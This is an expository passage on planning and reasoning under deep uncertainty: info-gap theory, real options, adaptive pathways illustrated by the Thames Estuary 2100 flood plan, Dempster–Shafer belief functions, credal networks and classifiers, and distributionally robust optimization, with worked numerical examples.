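*Info-gap theory* is an alternative for planners who have a best estimate but don't know how far to trust it. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim of the Technion in Israel set it out in a book in 2001. The planner first decides on the worst result that would still be acceptable. The robustness of a policy is then the largest error in the estimate at which the policy is still sure to meet this requirement:

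robustness(policy) = the largest α such that the policy meets the requirement for every error of size α or less

Suppose plan A yields 10 if the estimate is exactly right and loses 4 for each unit of error, while plan B yields 8 and loses 1 per unit. If the planner requires a yield of r, the robustness of A is (10 − r)/4 and that of B is 8 − r. Plan B cannot meet a requirement above 8 at all. For several requirements, this gives:

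| Required yield | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | More robust plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.25 | cannot meet it | A |
| 7.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | A |
| 7 | 0.75 | 1 | B |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3 | B |

The two plans are equally robust when (10 − r)/4 = 8 − r, which gives r = 22/3, or about 7.3. A is more robust above that value and B below it. A planner who trusted the estimate would always choose A, but one who needs only 7 should choose B, because it can tolerate a larger error. Ben-Haim and Demertzis (2016) describe the same kind of reversal in economic policy, where the planner gives up some performance to gain robustness.

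Unlike a central bank using robust control, the planner doesn't have to specify how large the error could be, only what the policy must achieve. This is often easier, because people tend to know what they need better than they know how wrong they are. A town's residents, for example, usually know how much water they must have.

### Is it new, and does it work?

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has been the theory's most persistent critic. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that info-gap is a form of maximin, although Ben-Haim had called it "radically different from all current theories". In the proof, the planner chooses a plan and a number α, and nature then picks the most harmful error of size α or less. The planner scores α if the plan still meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. If the requirement is 7, the best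 score the planner can guarantee is 1 with plan B and 0.75 with plan A, because any larger α would score 0. These scores match the table, so a planner who maximises the guaranteed score will always choose the plan that info-gap selects. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* adds that mathematicians already knew this measure as the "radius of stability".

Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose the planner believes that the error could be as large as 1. The worst yield is 6 for A and 7 for B, so maximin selects B. But if the planner needs a yield of 7.5, neither plan can guarantee it, and info-gap selects A because A provides that yield for errors up to 0.625, against 0.5 for B. A planner who has no idea how large the error could be cannot use ordinary maximin at all.

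Both points are correct, because the two men apply maximin to different things. Ben-Haim applies it to the yield, with a fixed limit on the error, while Sniedovich applies it to a score he constructed for the purpose. Ben-Haim accepts that maximin can always describe the choices of someone who follows info-gap. So the mathematics is not new, but info-gap requires planners to supply a different piece of information.

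Sniedovich's other objection matters more in practice. Info-gap tests a plan at increasing distances from the estimate only until the plan first fails, so conditions further out don't affect the result. Under deep uncertainty the estimate may be badly wrong, and then the analysis covers the wrong region. In one of his examples, an investor divides money between two securities and needs a return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, info-gap puts 60% of the money in the first security. As the estimates shift from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, that share rises from 0% to 100%.

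Ben-Haim answers that the analysis is not local, because it considers larger and larger errors, usually without limit. He agrees that a different estimate will usually lead to a different decision, but says that info-gap measures how wrong the estimate can be and doesn't assume it is right. This does not fully answer the objection, because the calculation still stops at the first failure. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) gives an example in which one option meets the requirement over most of the possible range and another violates it over most of the range. Info-gap ranks the second as more robust, because the first fails closer to the estimate.

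Ben-Haim also points to theorems showing that, under certain conditions, a more robust choice is more likely to succeed. Plans A and B meet such a condition because their yields fall steadily as the error grows. If the requirement is 7, B therefore succeeds whenever A does, and also when the error is between 0.75 and 1. This makes B at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities of different errors. The reasoning fails for options whose performance recovers at larger errors, like the first option in the example from the 2009 review.

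The dispute was still going on when Sniedovich (2022) reviewed a later account of the theory and noted that he had first raised both objections in 2006. Info-gap seems a sensible tool when results get steadily worse as the estimate gets further from the truth. When results may not follow that pattern, planners can repeat the analysis from several very different estimates, as Sniedovich advises, or sample the whole range of futures, as in RDM. They then have to decide how far that range extends, a decision that info-gap was supposed to make unnecessary.

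## When does it pay to wait or stay flexible?

Reviewing its water plan every five years allowed the Inland Empire's agency to respond to the climate instead of having to predict it. But keeping a decision open also has disadvantages, and economists have worked out when the benefits outweigh them.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a project costs 100, which the investor can never recover, and is equally likely to turn out to be worth 160 or 60. Investing now either gains 60 or loses 40, for an average gain of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, which is better than never investing. But if the investor will learn the project's value next year, they can wait and invest only if it is 160. Waiting gains 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30 on average, before any discount for the delay.

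The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about building on wild land, which nobody can later restore, and Claude Henry made it independently the same year. Arrow and Fisher used the term *quasi-option value* for the amount that expected news adds to the value of waiting. In the example, someone who waits but learns nothing gains only 10 on average, so the quasi-option value is 20. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A company that can invest later holds something like a financial option, and economists call such opportunities *real options*.

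The even odds are not essential. Let p be the probability that the project succeeds, and suppose that all the investor knows is that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Investing now is worth 60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40, and waiting is worth 60p. If the delay reduces the later gain by 10%, waiting is worth 54p:

| Probability of success | Invest now | Wait | Wait, with the gain cut by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
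| 0.3 | −10 | 18 | 16.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 42 | 37.8 |

With the 10% cut, waiting gives up 6 if the project succeeds but saves 40 if it fails, so investing now is better only if p is above about 0.87. Every probability in the range is below that, so maximality, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin all select waiting. The investor can therefore make this decision without settling on a probability.

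The argument works only if the news could change the decision. If the project were worth at least 100 either way, the investor would go ahead whatever the news and would gain nothing by waiting. The investor must also be able to get the news without investing. This condition fails in Manski's example of a new medical treatment, because doctors can learn about the treatment only by using it.

Waiting does not always keep more options open than acting. A government that postpones cuts in carbon emissions avoids spending money on equipment it may not need. But much of the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime will stay in the air for centuries, so the government also gives up the chance of a cooler climate. Judging which mistake would be harder to undo requires knowledge of climate and technology that the theory of options does not provide.

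### How ambiguity aversion affects timing

Ambiguity aversion strengthens the case for waiting in the investor's example. At even odds, waiting is better by 20. Under Gamma-maximin, the investor compares the lower expectations, which are 18 for waiting and −10 for not waiting, so waiting is better by 28.

Ambiguity can also make people act sooner. Suppose a company can take a certain gain of 10 now or wait for a chance of 30, but a rival may take the whole market first. At even odds, waiting is worth 15, so the company waits. If the chance of getting the 30 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the lower expectation of waiting is only 9, and a company that follows Gamma-maximin takes the 10 now. Jianjun Miao and Neng Wang showed in 2011 that the effect depends on whether the ambiguity is mainly about the payoff from acting or from waiting.

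An ambiguity-averse planner may also spend more now to have more choice later. Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, give the example of a sea wall with larger foundations, which engineers can raise later instead of replacing. Suppose an ordinary wall costs 100, and replacing it with a taller one would cost another 150. Larger foundations add 20 to the initial cost but reduce the cost of raising the wall to 40. If p is the probability that the city will need a taller wall, the expected costs are 100 + 150p for the ordinary wall and 120 + 40p for the adaptable one. The adaptable wall has the lower expected cost if p is above about 0.18. If p could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, either wall could have the lower expected cost, so maximality permits both. Under Gamma-maximin the planner chooses the adaptable wall, because its highest expected cost is 140 and the ordinary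 wall's is 175.

### Maps of possible routes

A city on a flood plain needs protection now, so it can't wait to act, but it can plan a sequence of measures and decide on the later ones when it knows more. The best-known method for this is *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published in 2013.

Planners first use a method such as scenario discovery to find the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its objective. These conditions are the measure's *adaptation tipping point*. A flood wall might reach it when the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on that figure and differ only on when it will be reached.

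Next, the planners list the measures that could take over at each tipping point and draw the possible sequences as a map. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, compare it to a metro map. Each line is a measure and ends at that measure's tipping point, and the stations are places to change to another line. The map shows which early choices would rule out later ones. Finally, the planners choose *signposts*, the quantities to monitor, and *triggers*, the values at which someone must start preparing the next measure.

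A trigger has to come well before the tipping point if the next measure takes a long time to build. Suppose a barrier can cope with another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise and a replacement takes 30 years:

| Rise per year | Years until the barrier is inadequate | Rise at which work must start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 125 | 38 cm |
| 10 mm | 50 | 20 cm |
| 20 mm | 25 | already too late |

The trigger depends on how fast the sea rises, even though the tipping point does not. Planners who wanted to avoid forecasting therefore still have to judge the fastest rise they should prepare for.

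The idea of a tipping point came from a study of Dutch water management and, according to *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, became one of the scientific concepts behind the long-term Dutch water strategy. The same work notes that when a measure reaches its limit, planners often overlook the option of accepting the change and lowering the objective.

### The Thames Estuary

London has tried this approach for longer than almost anywhere else. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, opened in 1984 to keep out storm tides from the North Sea. Its designers expected it to last until 2030. In 2012 England's Environment Agency published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan to protect the city for the rest of the century.

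Reeder, who worked at the agency, and Ranger explain that the planners started with the limits of the existing defences, then turned to climate projections. The planners asked how far the water could rise before the walls were too low, the barrier no longer protected London against a one-in-a-thousand-year storm tide, and even a modified barrier was inadequate. At about 5 metres of sea-level rise, it would become difficult to protect London in its present form at all.

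The planners first assumed that extreme water levels might rise by as much as 4.2 metres by 2100. Further research reduced this upper limit to 2.7 metres and put the most likely rise at 0.9 metres, but the near-term advice stayed the same. This is good evidence that the early steps did not depend on a precise forecast.

One of the plan's limits is how often the barrier can close. Operators close it when a tide would otherwise spill over the lower walls upstream, and engineers cannot maintain the gates properly if it closes more than about 50 times a year on average. Raising the upstream walls lets higher tides through safely, so the barrier has to close less often.

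The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and public attitudes, and reviews them every five years. The plan fixes the heights that the walls must reach at each stage, and the reviews can change the dates. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reported that the sea at the mouth of the estuary had risen by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe simulations of future closures that took account of sea-level rise, tidal cycles, storm surges and river flow. These showed that London would have to raise its upstream walls 15 years earlier than planned. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out the main changes that followed:

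| Step | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

The review also changed the ranking of the options. In 2012 the agency favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. By 2023 the costs and benefits of several options had become much closer, so the agency kept all of them open. If it had committed in 2012, it would have chosen without this information.

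Even the new dates may be too late. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it was closing more often than expected (The Greenwich Wire, 2026). A new one could cost at least £20 billion and take up to 30 years to build. If it took 30 years, a choice made in 2040 would produce a barrier in 2070. The government would have to start by 2030 to have one by 2060, and would have had to start in 2020 to have one by 2050. Publicly, the agency said only that it was assessing its options, including replacement.

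### When flexibility fails

Waiting stops paying when the expected damage from waiting exceeds the money it saves. With a discount rate of 3.5% a year, putting off a £20 billion barrier by one year saves £700 million. If a major flood in London would cost £100 billion, an extra year with the old barrier cancels that saving if it raises the chance of such a flood by 0.7 percentage points. That increase is seven times the yearly risk that the barrier's design allows, so waiting is easy to justify only while the gates are reliable.

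Options can also disappear while people wait. A new barrier needs land on both banks, and the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* notes that demand for land along the estuary is very high. Until the agency chooses a site, it needs rights to the land for every option, including flood storage on four areas of marsh. Keeping all the options open restricts what other people can build and becomes more expensive the longer the agency takes to choose.

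Signals may come too late because the signposts are noisy. *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* (Rosanes) reports that operators have closed the barrier more than 221 times since 1982. Fifty of those closures came in the stormy season of 2013–14, and the rest of the period averaged about four a year. After that winter, the agency told Carbon Brief that its limit applied to the average over time, so one bad season did not breach it. This was reasonable, because a planner who reacted to every stormy winter would build far too early. But it takes years of data to show that an average has changed, which leaves less time to build.

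The Financial Times report put closures at 50 a year by 2035, far above the past average. If that happens, the barrier will reach its limit 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The Environment Agency plans to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods from 2035, which should reduce closures, but parts of west London will then need other protection.

Some futures may also be too extreme for any of the routes to handle. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) describes a study by Britain's Met Office and the University of Bristol that projects a sea-level rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100. In the study's "reasonable worst-case scenario", ice sheets become unstable and the sea rises by more than 15 metres by 2300. That is three times the level at which Reeder and Ranger expect London to have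 difficulty surviving in its present form. In *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*, Hall, Harvey and Manning planned as far as 2300 for rises that the IPCC considers plausible, and found that the city would need a new barrier, higher walls and powerful pumps to drain the river while the barrier was shut.

Even a clear, early signal is useless if nobody acts on it, and the same is true of the triggers in AI companies' safety frameworks. Many landowners are responsible for London's upstream walls, and Rosanes reports that some people inside the Environment Agency doubt it can get enough of them to cooperate. The expected cost of the whole plan up to 2100 has risen by half since 2012, to £16.2 billion, and the agency has acknowledged that the money available from government falls short of that. Each government has a reason to leave the bill to the next,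 and a flexible plan makes the delay easier to defend.

The Thames reviews did respond to new evidence, but so far they have mostly changed dates, which is much easier than paying for walls. Evidence from elsewhere is also scarce. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018), who helped to develop such plans in Britain and the Netherlands, cite an earlier finding that hardly anyone had evaluated how useful the method is to decision-makers. A government could make its triggers more credible by deciding in advance who must act when one is reached and where the money will come from, but it would lose some flexibility.

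## How do AI systems represent ignorance?

The people who revise London's flood plan can discuss what they don't know, but a computer program has to represent what is unknown as numbers that it can update when new data arrive. By the early 1980s, this was a practical problem for the builders of *expert systems*, programs that imitated the reasoning of doctors and other specialists. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, explain that they were dissatisfied with both purely probabilistic methods and the scoring system they had used instead. They turned to a theory that the statistician Arthur Dempster had started in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer had developed in a 1976 book.

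### Belief functions

Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 among single possibilities. In Dempster–Shafer theory, some of that total can rest on a set of possibilities without any further division. Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, gives the example of a car whose sensor has classed an object ahead as either a pedestrian or a vehicle. There is a 10% chance that the sensor is faulty, in which case the object could be anything. The *mass* on {pedestrian, vehicle} is therefore 0.9, and the mass on {pedestrian, vehicle, something else} is 0.1. Every claim then gets two numbers:

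belief(claim) = total mass of the sets that lie wholly inside the claim

plausibility(claim) = total mass of the sets that overlap the claim

| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or vehicle | 0.9 | 1 |
| Something else | 0 | 0.1 |

The gap between the two numbers is the mass that neither supports the claim nor counts against it. For "pedestrian" the gap is 1, because the sensor provides no evidence about which of the two the object is. Splitting the 0.9 into 0.45 for each would hide that lack of evidence.

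Belief in a claim and belief in its denial need not add up to 1. In *Two theories of probability*, Shafer's elderly neighbour hesitantly reports that Shafer's house was once a quarry office. Shafer gives the report a belief of 0.2 and its denial a belief of 0, since he has no evidence against it.

Ellsberg's urn also fits this scheme, with a mass of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. Black then has belief 0 and plausibility 2/3, which are its lower and upper probabilities. Every belief function corresponds to a credal set, which contains all the distributions that give each claim a probability at least as high as its belief. But some credal sets do not correspond to any belief function, such as the set that represents what you know about two fair coins that may be linked in some unknown way.

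### Conflicting witnesses

*Dempster's rule* combines evidence from independent sources. Suppose one witness, who is 80% reliable, accuses Ann of a theft that only one person committed. Another, who is 75% reliable, accuses Ben. If a witness is unreliable, the accusation tells us nothing either way. There are four cases:

| | Second witness reliable (0.75) | Second witness unreliable (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
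| First witness reliable (0.8) | Contradiction: 0.6 | Ann: 0.2 |
| First witness unreliable (0.2) | Ben: 0.15 | Anyone: 0.05 |

The witnesses cannot both be right, so the rule discards the 0.6 and divides the other masses by the remaining 0.4. Ann gets 0.5, Ben gets 0.375, and 0.125 stays uncommitted. The plausibility of Ann's guilt is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that the same step can make a diagnosis certain even though two doctors both consider it very unlikely. In the version in *Zadeh Example*, one doctor gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01, while the other gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The only diagnosis that both doctors allow is a tumour, with a joint mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 and divides 0.0001 by itself, so the tumour becomes certain. *An introduction to DSmT*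 (2009) points out that the result is the same however small the two doctors' probabilities for a tumour are, provided they are above zero.

Most of the proposed repairs keep the conflicting mass and put it somewhere else. Philippe Smets left it on the empty set, which can mean that the true answer is missing from the list. Ronald Yager moved it to the set of all the diagnoses. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assigned each contradiction to the pair of diagnoses involved, so most of the mass goes to "meningitis or concussion". *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares these repairs on a milder version of the example. With Zadeh's figures, the ranges from belief to plausibility are:

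| Rule | Tumour | Meningitis |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | 0 |
| Yager | 0.0001 to 1 | 0 to 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Dempster, if each doctor has a 1% chance of being unreliable | 0.015 to 0.02 | 0.490 to 0.495 |

The last row suggests that the doctors are more at fault than the rule. Each gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero, and a Bayesian who multiplied their probabilities together would also conclude that the patient has a tumour. A 1% allowance for error removes the problem. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that such allowances do not fix every case and that no theory can determine in advance when to trust the rule. The objection is fair, but few real sources are infallible, so some allowance should be routine.

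The repairs also have a drawback. When we apply Yager's rule to two reports at a time, the result can depend on the order in which we combine them. Suppose a third witness, who is 80% reliable, also accuses Ann. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.86 in her guilt in any order. Yager's rule gives 0.72 if we add the third witness's report last, but 0.24 if we combine the two accusations against Ann first.

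Dempster's rule is harder to defend as a way of updating on news about a random draw. If you learn that the ball from Ellsberg's urn is not yellow, the rule moves all the mass on {black, yellow} to black. Red then has a probability of 1/3 and black 2/3, as if the urn had never held any yellow balls. The credal set gives the same ranges before the news, but updating every distribution in it leaves the probability of red anywhere between 1/3 and 1, which is all the evidence supports.

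### Credal networks

Many AI systems reason about dozens of connected variables. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that influence it. Filling in these tables can require more precise probabilities than anyone can give. *30 Years of Credal Networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2021) gives the example of a 1951 American intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When asked for a probability, the people who wrote the report could agree only on a range from 0.2 to 0.8.

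A *credal network* is a Bayesian network whose tables contain sets of probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8. Traffic is heavy with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if it rains, and between 0.4 and 0.6 if it does not. (The figures come from an example in Cozman and Mauá's *Credal Networks* (2020).) The bounds on the probability of heavy traffic are

lower: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

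upper: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84

The network can also be used to infer rain from traffic. If traffic is heavy, the probability of rain is at least 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12) = 0.82 and at most 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. The lower bound combines the low end of one range with the high end of the other.

Such bounds always occur at some combination of extreme points of the sets in the tables, so in principle a program could try every combination. There are four here, but *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) describes a small network with about 69 billion. Cleverer algorithms avoid listing them all, and how well they can do depends on the network's shape and on what "independent" means. Under *strong independence*, the credal set is built from distributions that each treat the variables as independent. Under *epistemic irrelevance*, learning one variable merely leaves the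 range for the other unchanged. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, summarise the cost of exact bounds:

| Shape of the network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of hidden states, predicting the last one | Fast | Fast |
| Tree | Hard | Fast |
| At most one path between any two variables | Hard | Hard |
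| Several paths | Harder still | Harder still |

"Fast" means that the running time grows only as a power of the network's size. "Hard" means NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no fast method works in every case. Under strong independence, the problem in the third row has a fast algorithm if every variable is yes-or-no, and good approximations exist for networks that are close to trees. Computation in ordinary tree-shaped Bayesian networks is fast, so imprecision alone can make a problem hard.

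The choice of definition of independence also affects the answer. In an example from Mauá and colleagues, two switches are each off with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The lower probability that they are in the same position is 1/2 under strong independence and 5/11 under epistemic irrelevance. An analyst who chooses epistemic irrelevance only because it is faster to compute with may get wider bounds.

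### Possibility theory and probability boxes

*Possibility theory* is a simpler representation that takes less computation. It gives each outcome a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, and at least one outcome must have degree 1. A set of outcomes is as possible as its most possible member. Suppose an engineer thinks a repair will take three weeks (possibility 1), perhaps four (0.6) or at worst five (0.2). The probability of needing more than three weeks is then at most 0.6, so the probability of finishing in three is at least 0.4. The probability distributions that satisfy these limits form a credal set. Possibility theory is a special case of belief functions in which only nested sets have mass. In this example, the masses are 0.4 on {3}, 0.4 on {3, 4} and 0.2 on {3, 4, 5}.

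Possibility theory uses one number per outcome instead of one per set of outcomes, but it cannot express much. Every event must have either a lower probability of 0 or an upper probability of 1, so the theory cannot represent Ellsberg's urn, in which exactly a third of the balls are red.

A *probability box* suits numerical quantities such as the height of a flood. For every value x, it gives lower and upper limits on the probability that the quantity is at most x. Suppose the probability that a river stays below 2 metres is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the probability that it stays below 3 metres is between 0.9 and 1. The probability of a level between 2 and 3 metres can then be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. The credal set contains every distribution within the limits, including oddly shaped ones that an engineer might be able to rule out.

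### Classifiers that return several labels

A *credal classifier* that uses maximality returns every label that no other label beats on all the distributions in its credal set. Suppose that, of three earlier patients with the same symptoms, two had flu and one had a cold. One common method adds two imaginary patients whose illness is unknown. The probability of flu then ranges from 2/5 to 4/5 and that of a cold from 1/5 to 3/5, so the classifier returns both labels. If twenty of thirty earlier patients had flu, the probability of flu is at least 20/32, and the classifier returns flu alone. Limiting the imaginary patients to two also prevents the belief inertia that very wide credal sets cause.

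Neural networks need a different source of imprecision. A common one is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained from different random starting points. Suppose two networks both give "cat" a probability of 0.5 for one photograph, but give 0.9 and 0.1 for another. The average is 0.5 for both photographs, but the first is probably blurred and the second is probably unlike anything in the training data. The lowest and highest probabilities for each label define a credal set, in which the probability of "cat" is exactly 0.5 for the first photograph and between 0.1 and 0.9 for the second.

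Other networks produce imprecise outputs directly. *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) describes networks that output belief functions over sets of labels, and *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) reports that researchers have since adapted the idea to large language models.

### Do credal sets beat ordinary ensembles?

An ordinary ensemble also keeps its members' separate predictions, so a program can measure their disagreement without a credal set. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the set adds anything by building both representations from the same networks. It uses six types of network, each trained ten times.

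One test was whether uncertainty was higher for images unlike the training data. The score is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each representation, the table gives two of the three measures of uncertainty that they tried. The first two columns are for networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the third is for networks trained on ships:

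| Measure of uncertainty | House numbers | Clothing | Ships from other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: mutual information | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Ordinary: Wasserstein distance | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Credal: entropy difference | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| Credal: generalised Hartley | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.886 |

The best credal measure narrowly scored highest each time, but the choice of measure often mattered more than the choice of representation. In a second test, where the program could decline to classify uncertain images, the Wasserstein distance ranked first overall. On tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals, the best ordinary measure scored 0.9683 and the best credal measure scored 0.9680, a negligible difference.

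The generalised Hartley measure converts the credal set into masses on sets of labels and weights each mass by the logarithm of its set's size. This requires a calculation for every set of labels, and there are about a thousand sets for ten labels and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

These results are a reason for some caution about larger claims. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) train each member of an ensemble for a different degree of mismatch between the training data and later data. They report that this detects unfamiliar images better than both earlier credal methods and ordinary ensembles. But they measure the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty with mutual information, the weaker ordinary measure in the table, which may explain part of its worse performance. The improvement over other credal methods is better evidence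 that the training itself helps.

Computation matters too, since an ensemble of five requires training five networks. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) obtains a credal set from a single network. On the house-number test, it scored 0.885, compared with 0.943 for a credal set from five networks and 0.953 for one from ten. A credal version of a *Bayesian neural network*, which has a probability distribution over its internal weights instead of fixed values, scored 0.843.

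The evidence on *calibration* is more mixed. A classifier is well calibrated if, for instance, the labels it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports lower calibration error for credal ensembles than for ordinary ensembles and Bayesian neural networks. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compresses an ensemble into a single credal network that detects unfamiliar images about as well or better, but leaves matching the ensemble's calibration to future work. In *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026), calibration depended on the underlying network, and Bayesian neural networks tended to do better than networks that randomly switch off some of their units. That comparison scored one representative distribution from each credal set, so it could not show whether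 the sets were the right size.

### How can anyone check a set?

A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters the highest expected score when they report the probability they believe, such as a 0.7 chance of rain. Developers train and test ordinary classifiers with such rules. A forecaster whose credence runs from 0.6 to 0.8 has no single expected score to maximise, and several impossibility theorems show that no fixed rule of this kind always rewards forecasters for reporting their range honestly.

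*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proposes a way to reward forecasters for reporting their true range of probabilities. The person using the forecast can turn the range into a decision in different ways, for example by averaging or by assuming the worst. They tell the forecaster only how likely they are to use each method, because if they always took the average, reporting just that average, 0.7, would earn as much as reporting the whole range. The scheme solves the mathematical problem, but the score depends on the user's attitude to uncertainty as well as on the forecast.

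A range of probabilities can still be wrong. A credal classifier is *valid* if its set contains the true probabilities for every input, but this is hard to check because an image normally comes with one label, which does not reveal them. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) checks a weaker condition, that some mixture of the ensemble's predictions is calibrated. Every valid classifier meets this condition, but an invalid one can too. Suppose a disease has a probability of 0.9 for half of patients and 0.1 for the rest. A classifier that assigns exactly 0.5 to everyone is calibrated but wrong about every patient. Validity is not enough either, since a classifier that always gives the range 0 to 1 is valid but provides no information about a patient's risk.

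Researchers can test validity more directly if they have probabilities to compare the sets with. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) assumes training data with a probability for each label, which a researcher might estimate by asking many people to label the same image. Few datasets include such probabilities. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) instead calibrates its sets to contain a reference model's predictions 90% of the time, so any mistakes in that model carry over to the sets.

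Another approach tests the labels a program returns instead of its probabilities. In *conformal prediction*, the program adjusts its threshold on held-out examples until the set of labels contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) applies this method to credal sets whose validity is unknown. The 90% is an average over all cases, so the rate can be much lower for rare ones. The method also assumes that new data resemble the held-out examples, so the rate is not guaranteed for the unfamiliar images that the credal sets are supposed to flag.

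## How do learning systems guard against worst cases?

A hospital that buys an image classifier will use it on scanners and patients unlike those in the training data. In ordinary training, developers choose the model with the lowest average *loss*, a number for how bad its errors are, on the training examples. In *distributionally robust optimization*, they treat those examples as only a rough guide to future data. They choose an *ambiguity set* of distributions that the model might meet, and look for the model θ that solves

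minimise over θ: max over Q in the ambiguity set of E_Q[loss(θ)]

Because a loss is a negative utility, distributionally robust optimization is Gamma-maximin with the ambiguity set as the credal set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024) trace the method to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

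Suppose a developer must choose between two classifiers with these error rates:

| Model | Larger group (90% of the data) | Smaller group (10%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 40% |
| Y | 7% | 12% | 7.5% | 12% |

Ordinary training favours X. If the ambiguity set contains every mix of the two groups, the worst mix for either model is the smaller group alone, so the robust choice is Y. Researchers call this version *group DRO*.

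Few hospitals will see only patients from the smaller group, so the developer might consider a narrower range of mixes. If the smaller group's share is s, X's error rate is 0.02 + 0.38s and Y's is 0.07 + 0.05s, so Y has the lower error rate when s is above about 15%. If the share could reach 20%, the worst-case error rate is 9.6% for X and 8% for Y. If it could reach only 12%, X is better throughout the range.

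### How large should the set be?

One way to define the set is to limit a *divergence* from the training data P, such as the relative entropy that economists use in robust control. Another common choice is the chi-squared divergence:

D(Q, P) = Σ P(s) × (Q(s)/P(s) − 1)²

If the set contains every Q with a divergence of at most r, and r is small, the largest expected loss is the average loss plus √r times the standard deviation of the loss. Robust training then amounts to ordinary training with a penalty for variation in the loss. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result for other divergences.

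Statistics can help to set r. By a formula in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025), a set for two groups contains the true mix with about 95% confidence if r is 3.84 divided by the number of examples. For the two classifiers, this gives:

| Training examples | Smaller group's share | Worst case for X | Worst case for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 8.0% | 7.8% |
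| 1,000 | 8.1% to 11.9% | 6.5% | 7.6% |

With more data, the set shrinks and the choice switches from Y to X. But the formula accounts only for sampling error. If the smaller group makes up 30% of patients at the hospital that buys the classifier, even a million training examples from elsewhere would not add that mix to the set. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the real loss only if the set contains the real distribution.

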